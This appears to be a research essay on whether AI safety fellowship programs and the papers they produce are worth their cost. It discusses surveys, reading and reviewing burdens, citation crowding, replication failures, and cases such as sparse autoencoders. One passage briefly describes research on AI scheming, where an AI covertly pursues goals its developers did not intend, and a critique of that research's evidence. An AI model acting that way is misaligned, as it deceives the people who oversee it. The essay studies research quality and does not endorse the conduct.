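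The same survey suggests that much of the training doesn't come from writing a paper. Of the alumni, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Some complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a talk took time away from research.

### What alumni surveys can establish

Of the survey's respondents, 78% were working on alignment or AI control, either in a job or independently, and 68% had published alignment research during the program or since, most commonly as a forum post. But only 46% of alumni responded, 72 people in all, so the share of all alumni doing safety work could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were, to about 90%, if all of them were. The real figure is probably nearer the top of that range, since MATS now reports 75% for all its alumni in a slightly broader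 category.

MATS also reports that 78% of survey respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Another 10% said the program brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The 78% figure is hard to interpret because it combines two very different answers. Someone who thinks there was a 20% chance that their paper depended on MATS could honestly answer "possibly".

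Even careful respondents can only guess what they would have done otherwise, and there is some reason to doubt their guesses. 30% of alumni said they would have attended without any stipend, and people that keen to do safety research might well have found another way to do it.

Two programs that send the same share of fellows into AI safety can differ greatly in value, depending on how many would have gone anyway. Suppose 100 fellows cost $39,000 each and 75 of them go on to work in AI safety. If 60 would have done so without the program, it has added 15 researchers at $260,000 each. If 70 would have, it has added five at $780,000 each.

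Adding a person to the field also doesn't necessarily add good research. If a fellow takes a job that somebody equally good would otherwise have filled, the gain is small. Żurek's review suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, so there may be plenty of competition for junior posts. But programs may save employers the work of finding and assessing candidates, and a survey of fellows wouldn't measure that benefit.

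### The missing comparison group

The audit of 17 programs found that none had published a comparison group or chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave the full cost per outcome. Only AI Safety Camp, which has one of the smaller budgets, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. After the audit appeared, another program, ML4Good, published its own assessment with a response rate and costs but no comparison group.

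These gaps leave open whether fellows succeed because of the program or because programs choose people who would have succeeded anyway, since both would produce the same placement rates and lists of papers. The gaps don't show that the programs fail.

The auditor proposed a fairly cheap way to estimate what a program does for applicants near its cutoff. Most programs score their applicants, and those just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so the study would compare how many in each group work on AI safety 18 months later. Much of this information is already public, so the study wouldn't need a survey or require any mentor to take a different fellow. Single programs are too small to give a reliable estimate, but several could pool their data.

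The main objection to this design is that impact is heavy-tailed, and a comparison near the cutoff would exclude the people likely to have the most. Someone who works with ML4Good wrote that its organizers run a course of 15 people mostly for the best three, whom they often expect to have more impact than the other twelve combined. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the least difference to them. A fellowship might multiply what an exceptional person achieves, or it might be one of several good options they had.

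Heavy tails also limit what any comparison could detect. If a program raised the share of people working in safety from 55% to 75%, a simple comparison with about 85 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If it doubled the chance of producing a hit from 1% to 2%, the same chance of detecting the change would require about 2,300 people in each group, roughly the number of fellows expected to graduate from all programs combined in 2026. A good study could therefore show within a few years whether fellowships bring people into the field, but probably not whether they produce more hits.

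A randomized trial would face the same problem with numbers, along with other practical problems. One commenter suggested admitting people by lottery from among the strongest applicants. The participant on MATS's side objected that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and that with only a few years before very advanced AI, wasting a cohort could be a serious loss. Neither objection applies to following up rejected applicants, because that wouldn't change who gets in.

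### Counting the hits

A funder might try to avoid these problems by looking at the whole record of hits-based funding and asking whether the hits justified the total spending. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford proposed doing this for large foundations. One version was to take the ten largest from 1975 to 2000, add up the value of their greatest successes, and divide it by their total spending. Hurford would have been "pretty convinced" by the model even if the result was only about as good as giving cash to poor households, because most foundations don't aim to do the most good.

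Hurford worried that hits-based giving without good selection might amount to giving at random, and that the famous successes might reflect survivorship bias. He offered $1,500 for an answer, then raised the offer to $2,000. In a revised, more manageable plan, judges would have compared 40 grants from ten foreign-aid funders, five inclined toward risky bets and five toward proven programs, without knowing which funder had made each grant. This plan couldn't have measured how often hits occur, because it would have deliberately included the grants that looked most successful.

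The project stopped in August 2017 for lack of data. Most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000. AI safety programs are young enough to avoid the same gap if they keep a list of every project they fund, including the ones that never become papers.

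## What do additional papers cost readers and reviewers?

The fifth premise of the defense is that people notice and use an important result once it exists. But readers have limited time, so they could notice fewer important results even if a field produces more of them.

### A model of limited reading

Suppose, for illustration, that a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 1% of them are hits, and readers can examine 500. If they choose at random, they find an average of five of the ten hits. Now suppose output doubles and the hit rate falls to 0.7% because the added papers are worse on average. There are 14 hits, but readers examine only a quarter of the papers and find an average of 3.5 hits.

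When people choose papers at random, the number of hits they find is the number of papers they can read times the hit rate. If there are already more papers than they can read, and the added papers are as good as the old ones, readers would still find five hits.

Readers choose papers by title, abstract, author reputation, peer review and recommendations rather than at random. Suppose a filter labels each paper as promising or unpromising and is equally accurate for hits and other papers. Readers examine the papers labeled promising first and spend any remaining time on the rest.

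| How often the filter is right | Hits found among 1,000 papers | Hits found among 2,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 5 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 14 |

The extra papers help if the filter is good, even though they are worse on average, but with a poor filter they cause readers to miss some of the hits they would otherwise have found. The break-even point is just under 70%. Peer reviewers find strong papers hard to rank, so it's unclear whether a real field is above or below that point.

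Sorting also takes time. If it takes six minutes to sort a paper and two hours to read one, sorting 1,000 papers takes as long as reading 50 in full, and sorting 2,000 takes as long as reading 100. Once sorting time is counted, doubling output lowers the number of hits found from 7.6 to 6.5 with the 70% filter, but still raises it from 8.6 to 11 with the 80% filter.

Reading capacity is fixed in the model, but fellows read papers as well as write them. If the number of readers grows as fast as the number of papers, readers can examine 1,000 of the 2,000 papers and find seven hits even by choosing at random. So it matters whether the extra papers come from new researchers or from the same researchers writing more.

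### Crowding in large fields

The best-known evidence that too many papers can slow a field comes from *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021). It examines 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, grouped into 241 Web of Science subjects.

They propose two mechanisms. In the first, overloaded readers and reviewers can't consider each new paper on its merits, so they make sense of it by relating it to papers they already know. Authors respond by tying their work to famous papers, and an idea that doesn't fit a familiar category is less likely to get published, read or cited.

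The second mechanism is competition among new ideas. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far. Similarly, a new paper in a small field can gain attention gradually through preferential attachment, but in a crowded field too many other new papers compete for the same attention.

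Citations became more concentrated as fields grew. In electrical and electronic engineering, the shares of citations changed as follows:

| Papers published per year | Top 0.1% of papers | Top 1% of papers | Bottom half of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also became harder to displace as fields grew. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the next year's list. The predicted rank correlation between the lists was 0.25 when a field published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

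New papers in larger fields were less likely to ever reach the top 0.1%, and those that did got there faster. For papers from 1980, the predicted median time to reach the top 0.1% was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. A paper in a large field that didn't attract attention immediately had little chance of gaining it later. This is a problem for hits-based funding if the most valuable papers take years to understand.

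Chu and Evans acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out other causes. The main alternative is age. A new field may try many approaches until it settles on a productive set of papers, which then supports its growth, so the field would become larger and more settled without one causing the other. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they tested this with a regression that included both size and calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the year-to-year correlation, about the same as 15 years of aging.

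At that rate, a hundredfold increase in papers would raise the correlation by 0.18. The simple comparison between 1,000 and 100,000 papers gave a difference of 0.49, so much of the original pattern may come from age and lasting differences between subjects. Some of the effect seems to come from changes in what people cite. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top 1% paper when the field was ten times larger.

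Concentration isn't necessarily a sign of stagnation, either. *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers* (Varga, 2022) also found that citations were becoming more concentrated at the top, but that a growing share of papers had received at least a few citations since the mid-1990s. Varga's simulations suggest that concentration makes rankings more stable, because papers with a larger lead are harder to overtake. The stable lists and the rising shares at the top are therefore only partly separate evidence. Varga adds that researchers may be identifying important findings faster, in which case the stability would mean that they are selecting papers well.

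Another possible explanation is that the most-cited papers describe standard methods, which gain citations as more people use them. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) rejects this explanation for physics because the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods. This evidence comes from one journal, and the explanation could still hold in other fields.

### Problems with measuring disruption

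Chu and Evans also found that papers in larger fields were less "disruptive". The disruption index of a paper is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The idea is that a disruptive paper replaces the work it drew on, so people stop citing that work. The predicted share of papers with a positive D was 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27% with 10,000 and 13% with 100,000. The share in the top 5% of all papers by disruption fell from 8.8% to 3.6% to 0.6%.

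Taken at face value, these figures imply that larger fields produce more highly disruptive papers in total, even though the share of such papers falls steeply. Multiplying the shares by field size gives about 88 highly disruptive papers a year in the smallest field, 360 in the middle one and 600 in the largest. In the reading model, this would mean more hits but a lower hit rate, and the outcome would depend on the filter.

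Later critics have questioned whether the index measures disruption at all. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that reference lists have grown much longer. The average in *Nature* rose from 7 references per paper in 1970 to 51 in 2020. Longer lists increase k, which pushes D toward zero whether or not research has changed. This directly affects the results for highly disruptive papers. It has less effect on the share of papers with a positive D, because k doesn't change D's sign, though changes in self-citation and errors in the data can.

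One such error is missing references. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum D of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued that this explained most of the decline in disruption that Park, Leahey and Funk reported in a widely cited 2023 study. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the critics found that 93 of 100 randomly sampled papers with a D of 1 had references the database had missed.

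*Nature* published the critique in August 2026 along with a reply. VUB, the Brussels university that led the critique, reports that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that a large decline remains even with the critics' data and model, and that a fifth of the works in those data weren't research. This dispute is about change over time, whereas Chu and Evans compared fields of different sizes. But missing references would distort their comparison too if references are missing more often in small fields or in the years when fields were small.

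Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, examined another study's country-level results for the index. Iraq had the highest share of papers with a positive score, at 57.5%, followed by Nigeria at 56%, while China had 26.9%. The ten highest-scoring countries published an average of 1,836 papers, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index reflects the referencing habits of small research systems. A similar effect could explain why small fields score highly.

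*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruption, including some that don't use citations. Three of its five authors wrote the 2023 study, so the collection isn't an independent assessment. It also lists exceptions, including a rise in disruption in AI research after 2014, when the number of AI papers was growing quickly.

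The first four of Chu and Evans's six predictions don't use the disruption index, so these criticisms don't affect the results on concentration and turnover. The claim that crowding prevents new ideas from replacing old ones is much less secure.

### AI safety is still a small field

The strongest effects were in fields with tens of thousands of papers a year. AI safety has only around 1,000 a year at the major conferences, and even with preprints and workshop papers it is far smaller than electrical engineering. Based on Chu and Evans's figures, the list of most-cited papers in a field that size still changes a great deal from year to year. Their supplement's estimate implies that doubling the number of papers would raise the list's year-to-year correlation by only about 0.03.

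However, AI safety shares its readers and reviewers with other fields. The economist Joshua Graff Zivin noted in Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) that fields can overlap, which makes their size hard to define. Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, and safety researchers have to follow much of it. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that submissions to ICLR rose from roughly 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026.

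Chu and Evans's study gives little support to the claim that fellowship papers are slowing safety research down, whether the relevant field is AI as a whole or only AI safety. Crowding is a more serious problem in AI as a whole, but fellowships contribute very little to it. Even if fellows submitted all of the 700 to 870 papers they might write in 2026 to NeurIPS, those would be less than 3% of that year's submissions. Fellowships are a much larger part of AI safety, but that field is too small for the study's results to imply much crowding.

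### Submissions to an interpretability workshop

More direct evidence comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The last two editions were only seven months apart. The program chairs, who run paper selection, analyzed the submissions and reviews with Pangram, which estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

Much of the growth came from people working alone or submitting several papers. The share of submissions with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 200). Over the same period, the share whose first author was also first author on another submission rose from 6% to 19%. One person was first author on six. In the reading model, papers like these are the most likely to cause problems, because they add to the reading but add fewer readers than other papers do.

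The chairs used automated checks to flag abstracts that seemed heavily AI-written and papers with invented references, and one of the chairs then looked at every flagged paper. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions (about 7%) without review for incomprehensible abstracts or serious citation fabrications. Reviewers still often complained about having to read low-effort papers. The chairs, who are experts in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

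The selection process still seems to have separated the best papers from the rest. Over 90% of the spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written. Rejected papers had the most flagged text, and heavily flagged papers were accepted much less often. A reader who looked only at the spotlights would therefore have seen little AI-written text, but the chairs and reviewers had to do extra work.

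But AI-written reviews may weaken this filter. In 2026, half of the reviews had some flagged text and 17% were flagged throughout. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one clearly AI-written review and one clearly human-written review. On these papers, scores in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average than in the human-written ones. The sample is small, and the chairs didn't assign reviewers to use AI at random. Reviewers who use AI to write their reviews may already be less careful or more lenient, so the AI system may not explain the whole difference.

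Pangram detects a style of writing and doesn't measure the quality of the research. A careful researcher may use AI to improve the English in a sound paper, while another may write up careless AI-run experiments by hand. The tool can also misclassify text. The link between flagged text and rejection is hard to interpret because reviewers may also notice the style and mark a paper down for it.

The data also don't separate fellowship papers from the rest, so although they show that safety reviewers have more to read, they don't show that fellowships are responsible. Fellows usually work with a mentor who becomes a co-author, so the rise in single-author papers probably has other causes. The chairs attribute the growth partly to the field's expansion and probably partly to AI tools, but they don't estimate how much each contributed.

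### How many hours peer review takes

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) estimates the reviewing time for the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026. With three reviews per paper at two hours each, the conference needed 184,254 hours, or 92 years of full-time work. Submissions to ICLR 2027 seem likely to exceed 60,000, and reviewing them would take about 360,000 hours on the same assumptions.

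Two hours per review may be too low. *A billion-dollar donation*, by Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, estimated that researchers spent over 100 million hours reviewing for journals in 2020. Its figures for the United States are 3.6 million reviews worth $1.51 billion at $69.25 an hour, or about six hours per review. Journal reviews may well take longer than conference reviews, so two to six hours is a plausible range.

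The number of reviews per paper varies too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites official figures of 76,139 reviews for the 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026, or 3.9 each. Reviewing a submission takes between about 6 hours (three reviews of two hours) and 23 hours (3.9 reviews of six hours). At $69.25 an hour, that costs about $400 to $1,600. ICLR accepted 27% of its submissions. A paper resubmitted until it was accepted, with the same chance each time, would need 3.6 attempts on average, and its reviews would cost $1,500 to $5,900 in total.

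Readers outside peer review also spend time on papers. If 1,000 researchers each spent one minute on an abstract, they would spend 17 hours in total, worth about $1,150. Even if nobody reads a paper in full, the time researchers spend deciding not to read it could cost as much as its peer review.

These costs are small compared with the $77,000 that each failure in the ten-project example could cost other people before the program did net harm. At $69.25 an hour, that is more than 1,100 hours of their time. Reading and reviewing alone are therefore unlikely to defeat the argument if hits are as valuable as in that example. But if the value of projects follows the estimated distribution of MATS citations, the average project is worth about $42,000 and costs $40,000. A few rounds of peer review could use up the $2,000 surplus.

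Valuing reviewers' time at an hourly wage may also understate the cost, because reviewers could be doing something more valuable. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* treats workload as this kind of opportunity cost and notes that total review counts can't show how much burden an additional paper adds. If reviewers respond to a larger load by reading every paper less carefully, other authors bear part of that burden.

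Peer review shows some signs of strain. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that ICLR has kept close to four reviews per paper since 2021, partly by requiring authors to review starting in 2025. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. *Execution and Evaluation* doesn't claim that ICLR's growth caused this, because several things changed at once. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) estimates from a survey that software engineering researchers each write 25 to 32 reviews a year, which takes 50 to 192 hours at two to six hours per review.

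However, more submissions haven't clearly made review decisions less reliable. The two NeurIPS experiments found similar levels of disagreement in 2014 and 2021, although submissions grew more than fivefold between them. Both took place before AI tools made it easy to produce a complete paper, so they don't show whether peer review can handle the current growth.

Experienced people seem to be scarcer than reviewers in general. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) compares conference records for 2024 and 2025. ICLR's submissions grew by 60% and its reviewer list by 105%, but its list of area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, grew by only 32%. At NeurIPS the increases were 38%, 50% and 19%. New authors can become reviewers quickly, but training someone to judge conflicting reviews takes years.

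### Mentors' time

Mentors are among these experienced people, and their time is part of the cost of a fellowship paper even when the program doesn't pay for it. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week on a fellow's project for twelve weeks. That is 24 hours, slightly more than the highest estimate for reviewing a paper once. At the average American professor's pay in *A billion-dollar donation*, about $102 an hour, that time is worth roughly $2,400. Subtracting this amount hardly matters in the ten-project example, where the average project is worth $69,000 more than it costs, but it turns the $2,000 surplus implied by MATS citations into a loss.

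The heavy tail also makes average pay a poor measure of what a mentor's time is worth. If a few researchers produce much of the field's most valuable work, an hour of their research time is worth far more than an hour of a typical professor's time. The defense relies on each fellow's project being a chance at a hit, so it should also include the chances that mentors give up in order to supervise.

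A mentor may not give up much, however, if the fellow is working on the mentor's ideas. At Anthropic, mentors pitch the projects, and a fellow may run experiments that the mentor wanted to do but had no time for. In that case, 24 hours of supervision could advance the mentor's research more than 24 hours of working alone. The time is harder to justify when the mentor spends it rewriting a paper with a weak result and answering its reviewers, because by then the fellow has already learned much of what they will from the project.

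## Do weak papers help or harm later research?

Every paper takes up some reading, reviewing and mentoring time, whether or not anyone believes it. Its effect on later research depends on whether other people use it. Supporters of producing many papers can argue that small papers add up, and that major results depend on them even when nobody remembers them. Opponents may worry that some of those papers are wrong and that later researchers will build on them anyway.

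### The Ortega and Newton hypotheses

The Ortega hypothesis holds that breakthroughs rest on many minor contributions by ordinary researchers. If so, a field may need hundreds of modest papers for each important one. The Newton hypothesis holds that breakthroughs rest mainly on earlier major work, which would mean that most modest papers could disappear without slowing the field down.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, turned both ideas into predictions about reference lists. Under the Ortega hypothesis, highly cited and ordinary papers should cite medium-impact work equally often. Under the Newton hypothesis, highly cited papers should cite earlier highly cited work more often than ordinary papers do.

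Papers from 2003 fitted the Newton hypothesis. In the life sciences, more than half of the references in the top 1% of papers went to other papers in the top 1%, and less than a tenth went to the bottom 90%. The pattern was weaker in the social sciences. Some of this would happen anyway, because highly cited papers appear in many reference lists. If citations follow a log-normal distribution with σ = 1.2, a random reference has a 13% chance of pointing to a top 1% paper. The evidence for the Newton hypothesis is therefore the gap between highly cited and ordinary papers in the share of their references that go to top papers.

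The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole had reached a similar result in 1972, using the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists. About 60% of the citations in those papers went to researchers at nine leading departments, which had 21% of all physicists. Less influential papers also mostly cited elite physicists. The Coles tentatively suggested that physics could manage with fewer physicists.

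Cole and Meyer (1985) tested that suggestion using the rise and fall in the hiring of assistant professors of physics between 1963 and 1975. Of those hired in the first three years, 45% received no citations over 11 years. But the proportion whose work was cited hardly changed as hiring changed, so larger intakes contained more cited physicists as well as more uncited ones. Cole accepted that this did not support the earlier suggestion. This result is more encouraging for fellowships that want to expand than the evidence from reference lists, although assistant professors had already passed far more selection than most fellows.

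Reference lists also miss some of the influence of minor papers. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1986) objected that if one paper combines ten small results, later authors may cite only that paper, and the ten go uncited. As Chu and Evans suggested, authors may also cite famous papers to show where their work belongs, without having relied on them much. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023), an analysis of over 30 million papers, found a positive citation correlation in the long term but a negative one in the short term. It notes that the Newton hypothesis still seems not to have been tested directly.

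Even if the Ortega hypothesis is true, it supports only minor papers that are sound. It also makes errors in minor papers more serious, because breakthroughs would depend on many such papers. Suppose a breakthrough depends on ten small results. If each has a 99% chance of being right, all ten are right about 90% of the time, but if each has a 90% chance, all ten are right only about 35% of the time.

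### How a wrong result spreads

Suppose a fellow reports that a simple classifier, applied to a model's internal activity, detects lies 95% of the time, when it really detects the topics that happened to come up in the lies. Some researchers cite the result as background, which does little damage. Then a second team uses the classifier to label data for its own experiment and gets wrong results without making any mistakes of its own. A third team makes the classifier the baseline that new methods have to beat, so better methods look worse than they are. Later, someone briefing a regulator says that researchers can detect lying in AI models with 95% accuracy, and leaves out the test conditions.

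Someone then has to find the problem and persuade others that it is real. In economics, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer found 56 comments on earlier papers in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020. The original authors replied to 37 of them, so these disputes took up time on both sides and at the journal. Many influential results never get an independent check. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found suitable replications for only 24 of the 89 studies it examined.

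### Citations to findings that failed to replicate

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that unreliable results spread widely. It covers 80 papers from three projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and general social science. Half of the papers failed to replicate, meaning the repeat did not find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By the end of 2019, those papers had on average 153 more citations than the ones that replicated, or about 16 more per year.

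The citation gap did not change significantly after the failed replications appeared. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure. Before the replications, experts had bet on which findings would hold up, and the findings they doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, though they say their data can't establish the cause. The gap could also arise with even-handed reviewers, because a surprising result is both more likely to be a fluke and more likely to attract attention.

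Coverage of the study itself shows how an error can spread. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, stated that papers that replicate are cited "153 times less", when 153 was the difference in the number of citations. The Horizons magazine article *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* then reported that non-replicable papers received over 150 times more citations. A blog post with the same title as the study, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), pointed out the mistake. If the average paper had about 438 citations, as in a larger version of the dataset, papers that failed to replicate had roughly 1.4 times as many citations as the others.

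Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, disputed the finding itself. One objection was that the original analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean. In these data, the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, a common remedy for this problem, which weakens the objection.

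The choice of papers matters more. Raff found 139 papers in the shared data and could not work out why the study used 80. The likely reason is that the study included only findings that experts had bet on, which left out 59 of the 100 psychology papers. Raff reran the analysis on the larger set in six ways, and none showed that papers that failed to replicate were cited more. A model that treated each field separately showed no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. In medicine and machine learning, papers that others could reproduce were cited more. The machine-learning result is the closest to AI safety, but Raff had chosen many of those papers out of personal interest.

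Critics also object to sorting papers into two groups on the basis of one replication each. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) attempted to replicate claims from 164 papers and succeeded for 49.3% of them by the usual test of statistical significance. Across 13 ways of defining success, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A replication may also fail because it was badly designed or because it differed from the original study in a way that nobody thought important. Experts may not be good at spotting unreliable findings either. The same project asked hundreds of experts to predict the outcomes of 132 replications, and The New York Times (2026) reported that they could not trust their instincts.

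Refuting unreliable findings seems to reduce their influence only slowly. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) tracked citations to 228 papers before and after a failed replication. They estimated that the failure lowered citations by 14% on average, from about 24 to 21 a year, and that the reduction grew with time. Methodological advances or other criticism may have caused some of the decline. Two earlier studies, including von Hippel (2022), found changes too small to distinguish from zero. Von Hippel argues that papers citing an original result should at least cite a replication alongside it.

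If a finding would have received 100 citations without a refutation, the 14% decline leaves roughly 86, and the 12% figure from Serra-Garcia and Gneezy implies that about 76 of those don't mention the refutation. Many of the 76 may be passing references, so the number may overstate how many researchers still rely on the finding.

### Cases in AI safety

Unreliable results are more likely in AI safety because its methods are new, researchers have not agreed on what counts as good evidence, and journalists and campaigners pick up results before anyone has replicated them. However, several of the clearest problems have involved large companies and leading conferences.

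One example is the sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people can understand. Anthropic published striking examples in 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind released hundreds of ready-made autoencoders, and many smaller groups built projects on the method.

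In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team posted negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had used them to try to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that were not in the training data. Linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers, did better, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines on a range of classification tasks.

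The early papers were right that autoencoders find features people can interpret, and autoencoders can still help researchers explore a model. The expectation that such features would also be useful for practical safety tasks was less well founded, and many teams invested in the method before these comparisons appeared. Steering vectors followed a similar course on a smaller scale, from the fellowship paper by Rimsky and colleagues to the later tests by Tan and colleagues.

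Benchmarks can spread errors further, because every developer who reports a score relies on the test behind it. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its name suggests. Across benchmarks of all kinds, not just safety ones, only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Many also tried to measure concepts with vague or disputed definitions, such as harmlessness. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when the difference between two models was due to chance, or when the test measured something else.

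A third case is research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The paper argued that both relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory to test.

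Their argument is about the quality of the evidence and does not establish that the conclusions about scheming were wrong. Dismissing a warning too soon can also do serious harm. A false alarm wastes effort and damages the field's credibility, while a false reassurance may lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

These cases weaken the claim that high-volume programs are the main source of influential errors. Readers pay more attention to work from famous organizations, so their mistakes are more likely to spread than those in an obscure fellowship paper. But fellows often choose methods that leading groups have made popular. If such a method has a hidden flaw, a large program can produce dozens of papers with the same flaw, and their agreement may look like independent confirmation.

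### An audit of alignment papers

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety claims should have stronger evidence when the consequences of being wrong could be more severe. Navaie registered a plan to check more systematically how far papers meet this and related standards, in which two people would code each paper in a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers.

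That study is still in progress. Navaie has reported a pilot of ten papers, which one person coded using five yes-or-no markers:

| Marker | Papers that met it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| States remaining risks, uncertainty or limitations | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
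| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

Papers did best on stating their limitations, but this criterion was easy to meet, since a substantive limitations section was enough. The four papers with worst-case results were all on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or robustness, where worst-case tests are the subject of the research. None of the papers on interpretability or on training models from human feedback reported worst-case results.

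The zero for independent verification is the most striking result, but it is hard to interpret. The marker depends on what a paper itself cites, and other teams usually can't replicate a result until it is published. The paper on refusal directions by Arditi and colleagues would get no credit for the later work that reproduced and refined its result. The pilot suggests that authors seldom arrange an outside check before publication, but it doesn't show how often anyone checks the work later.

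To test the scoring method, Navaie also scored eight hand-picked influential papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles. One person did most of the scoring. A second person scored three of the papers, and the two largely agreed (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every group, but the averages in the table are 0.75 for human feedback, 1 for both interpretability and robustness, and 0 for red-teaming. The principles that scored zero in all four groups were complete reporting and the systematic treatment of uncertainty.

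The eight papers included OpenAI's paper on instruction following and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, which trains models using a written set of principles. Poor scores are therefore not limited to newcomers. But neither the audit nor the pilot compares fellowship papers with others, or tests whether papers with low scores are more likely to be wrong.

### Is harm heavy-tailed too?

The argument for producing many papers relies on a few of them doing much more good than the rest, but a few may also do much more harm. Nobody seems to have measured how the harm from wrong papers is distributed, but it depends heavily on how many people use them, and some papers get far more attention than others.

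Suppose 20 teams each spend $40,000 on projects that depend on a false result. Together they lose $800,000, which is 80% of the value of the $1 million hit in the ten-project example. By the previous section's estimates, an unread paper costs others about $1,550 to $2,750 if it goes through peer review once and 1,000 researchers glance at its abstract. The false result would therefore cost as much as roughly 290 to 520 unread papers.

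If both good and harm grow with use, the heavy tail alone can't tell us which is larger. Let p be the share of papers that are wrong, and suppose for now that wrong papers get used as often as sound ones. Each use of a sound paper is worth b, and each use of a wrong one costs h. The average net value of a use is

(1 − p) × b − p × h

This total is positive when h/b is below (1 − p)/p. If 10% of papers are wrong, it is positive as long as using a wrong paper does less than nine times as much harm as using a sound one does good. If half are wrong, the harm must be smaller than the good. The number of uses multiplies both terms, so a heavier tail increases the size of the total without changing its sign. If the papers do net harm, making them more influential increases that harm.

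The result gets worse if the most used papers are the least reliable. If 20% of all papers are wrong, the limit on h/b is 4, but if 40% of the most used papers are wrong, the limit for them is 1.5. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's finding suggests that the most used papers are less reliable, while Raff's result for machine learning suggests the opposite.

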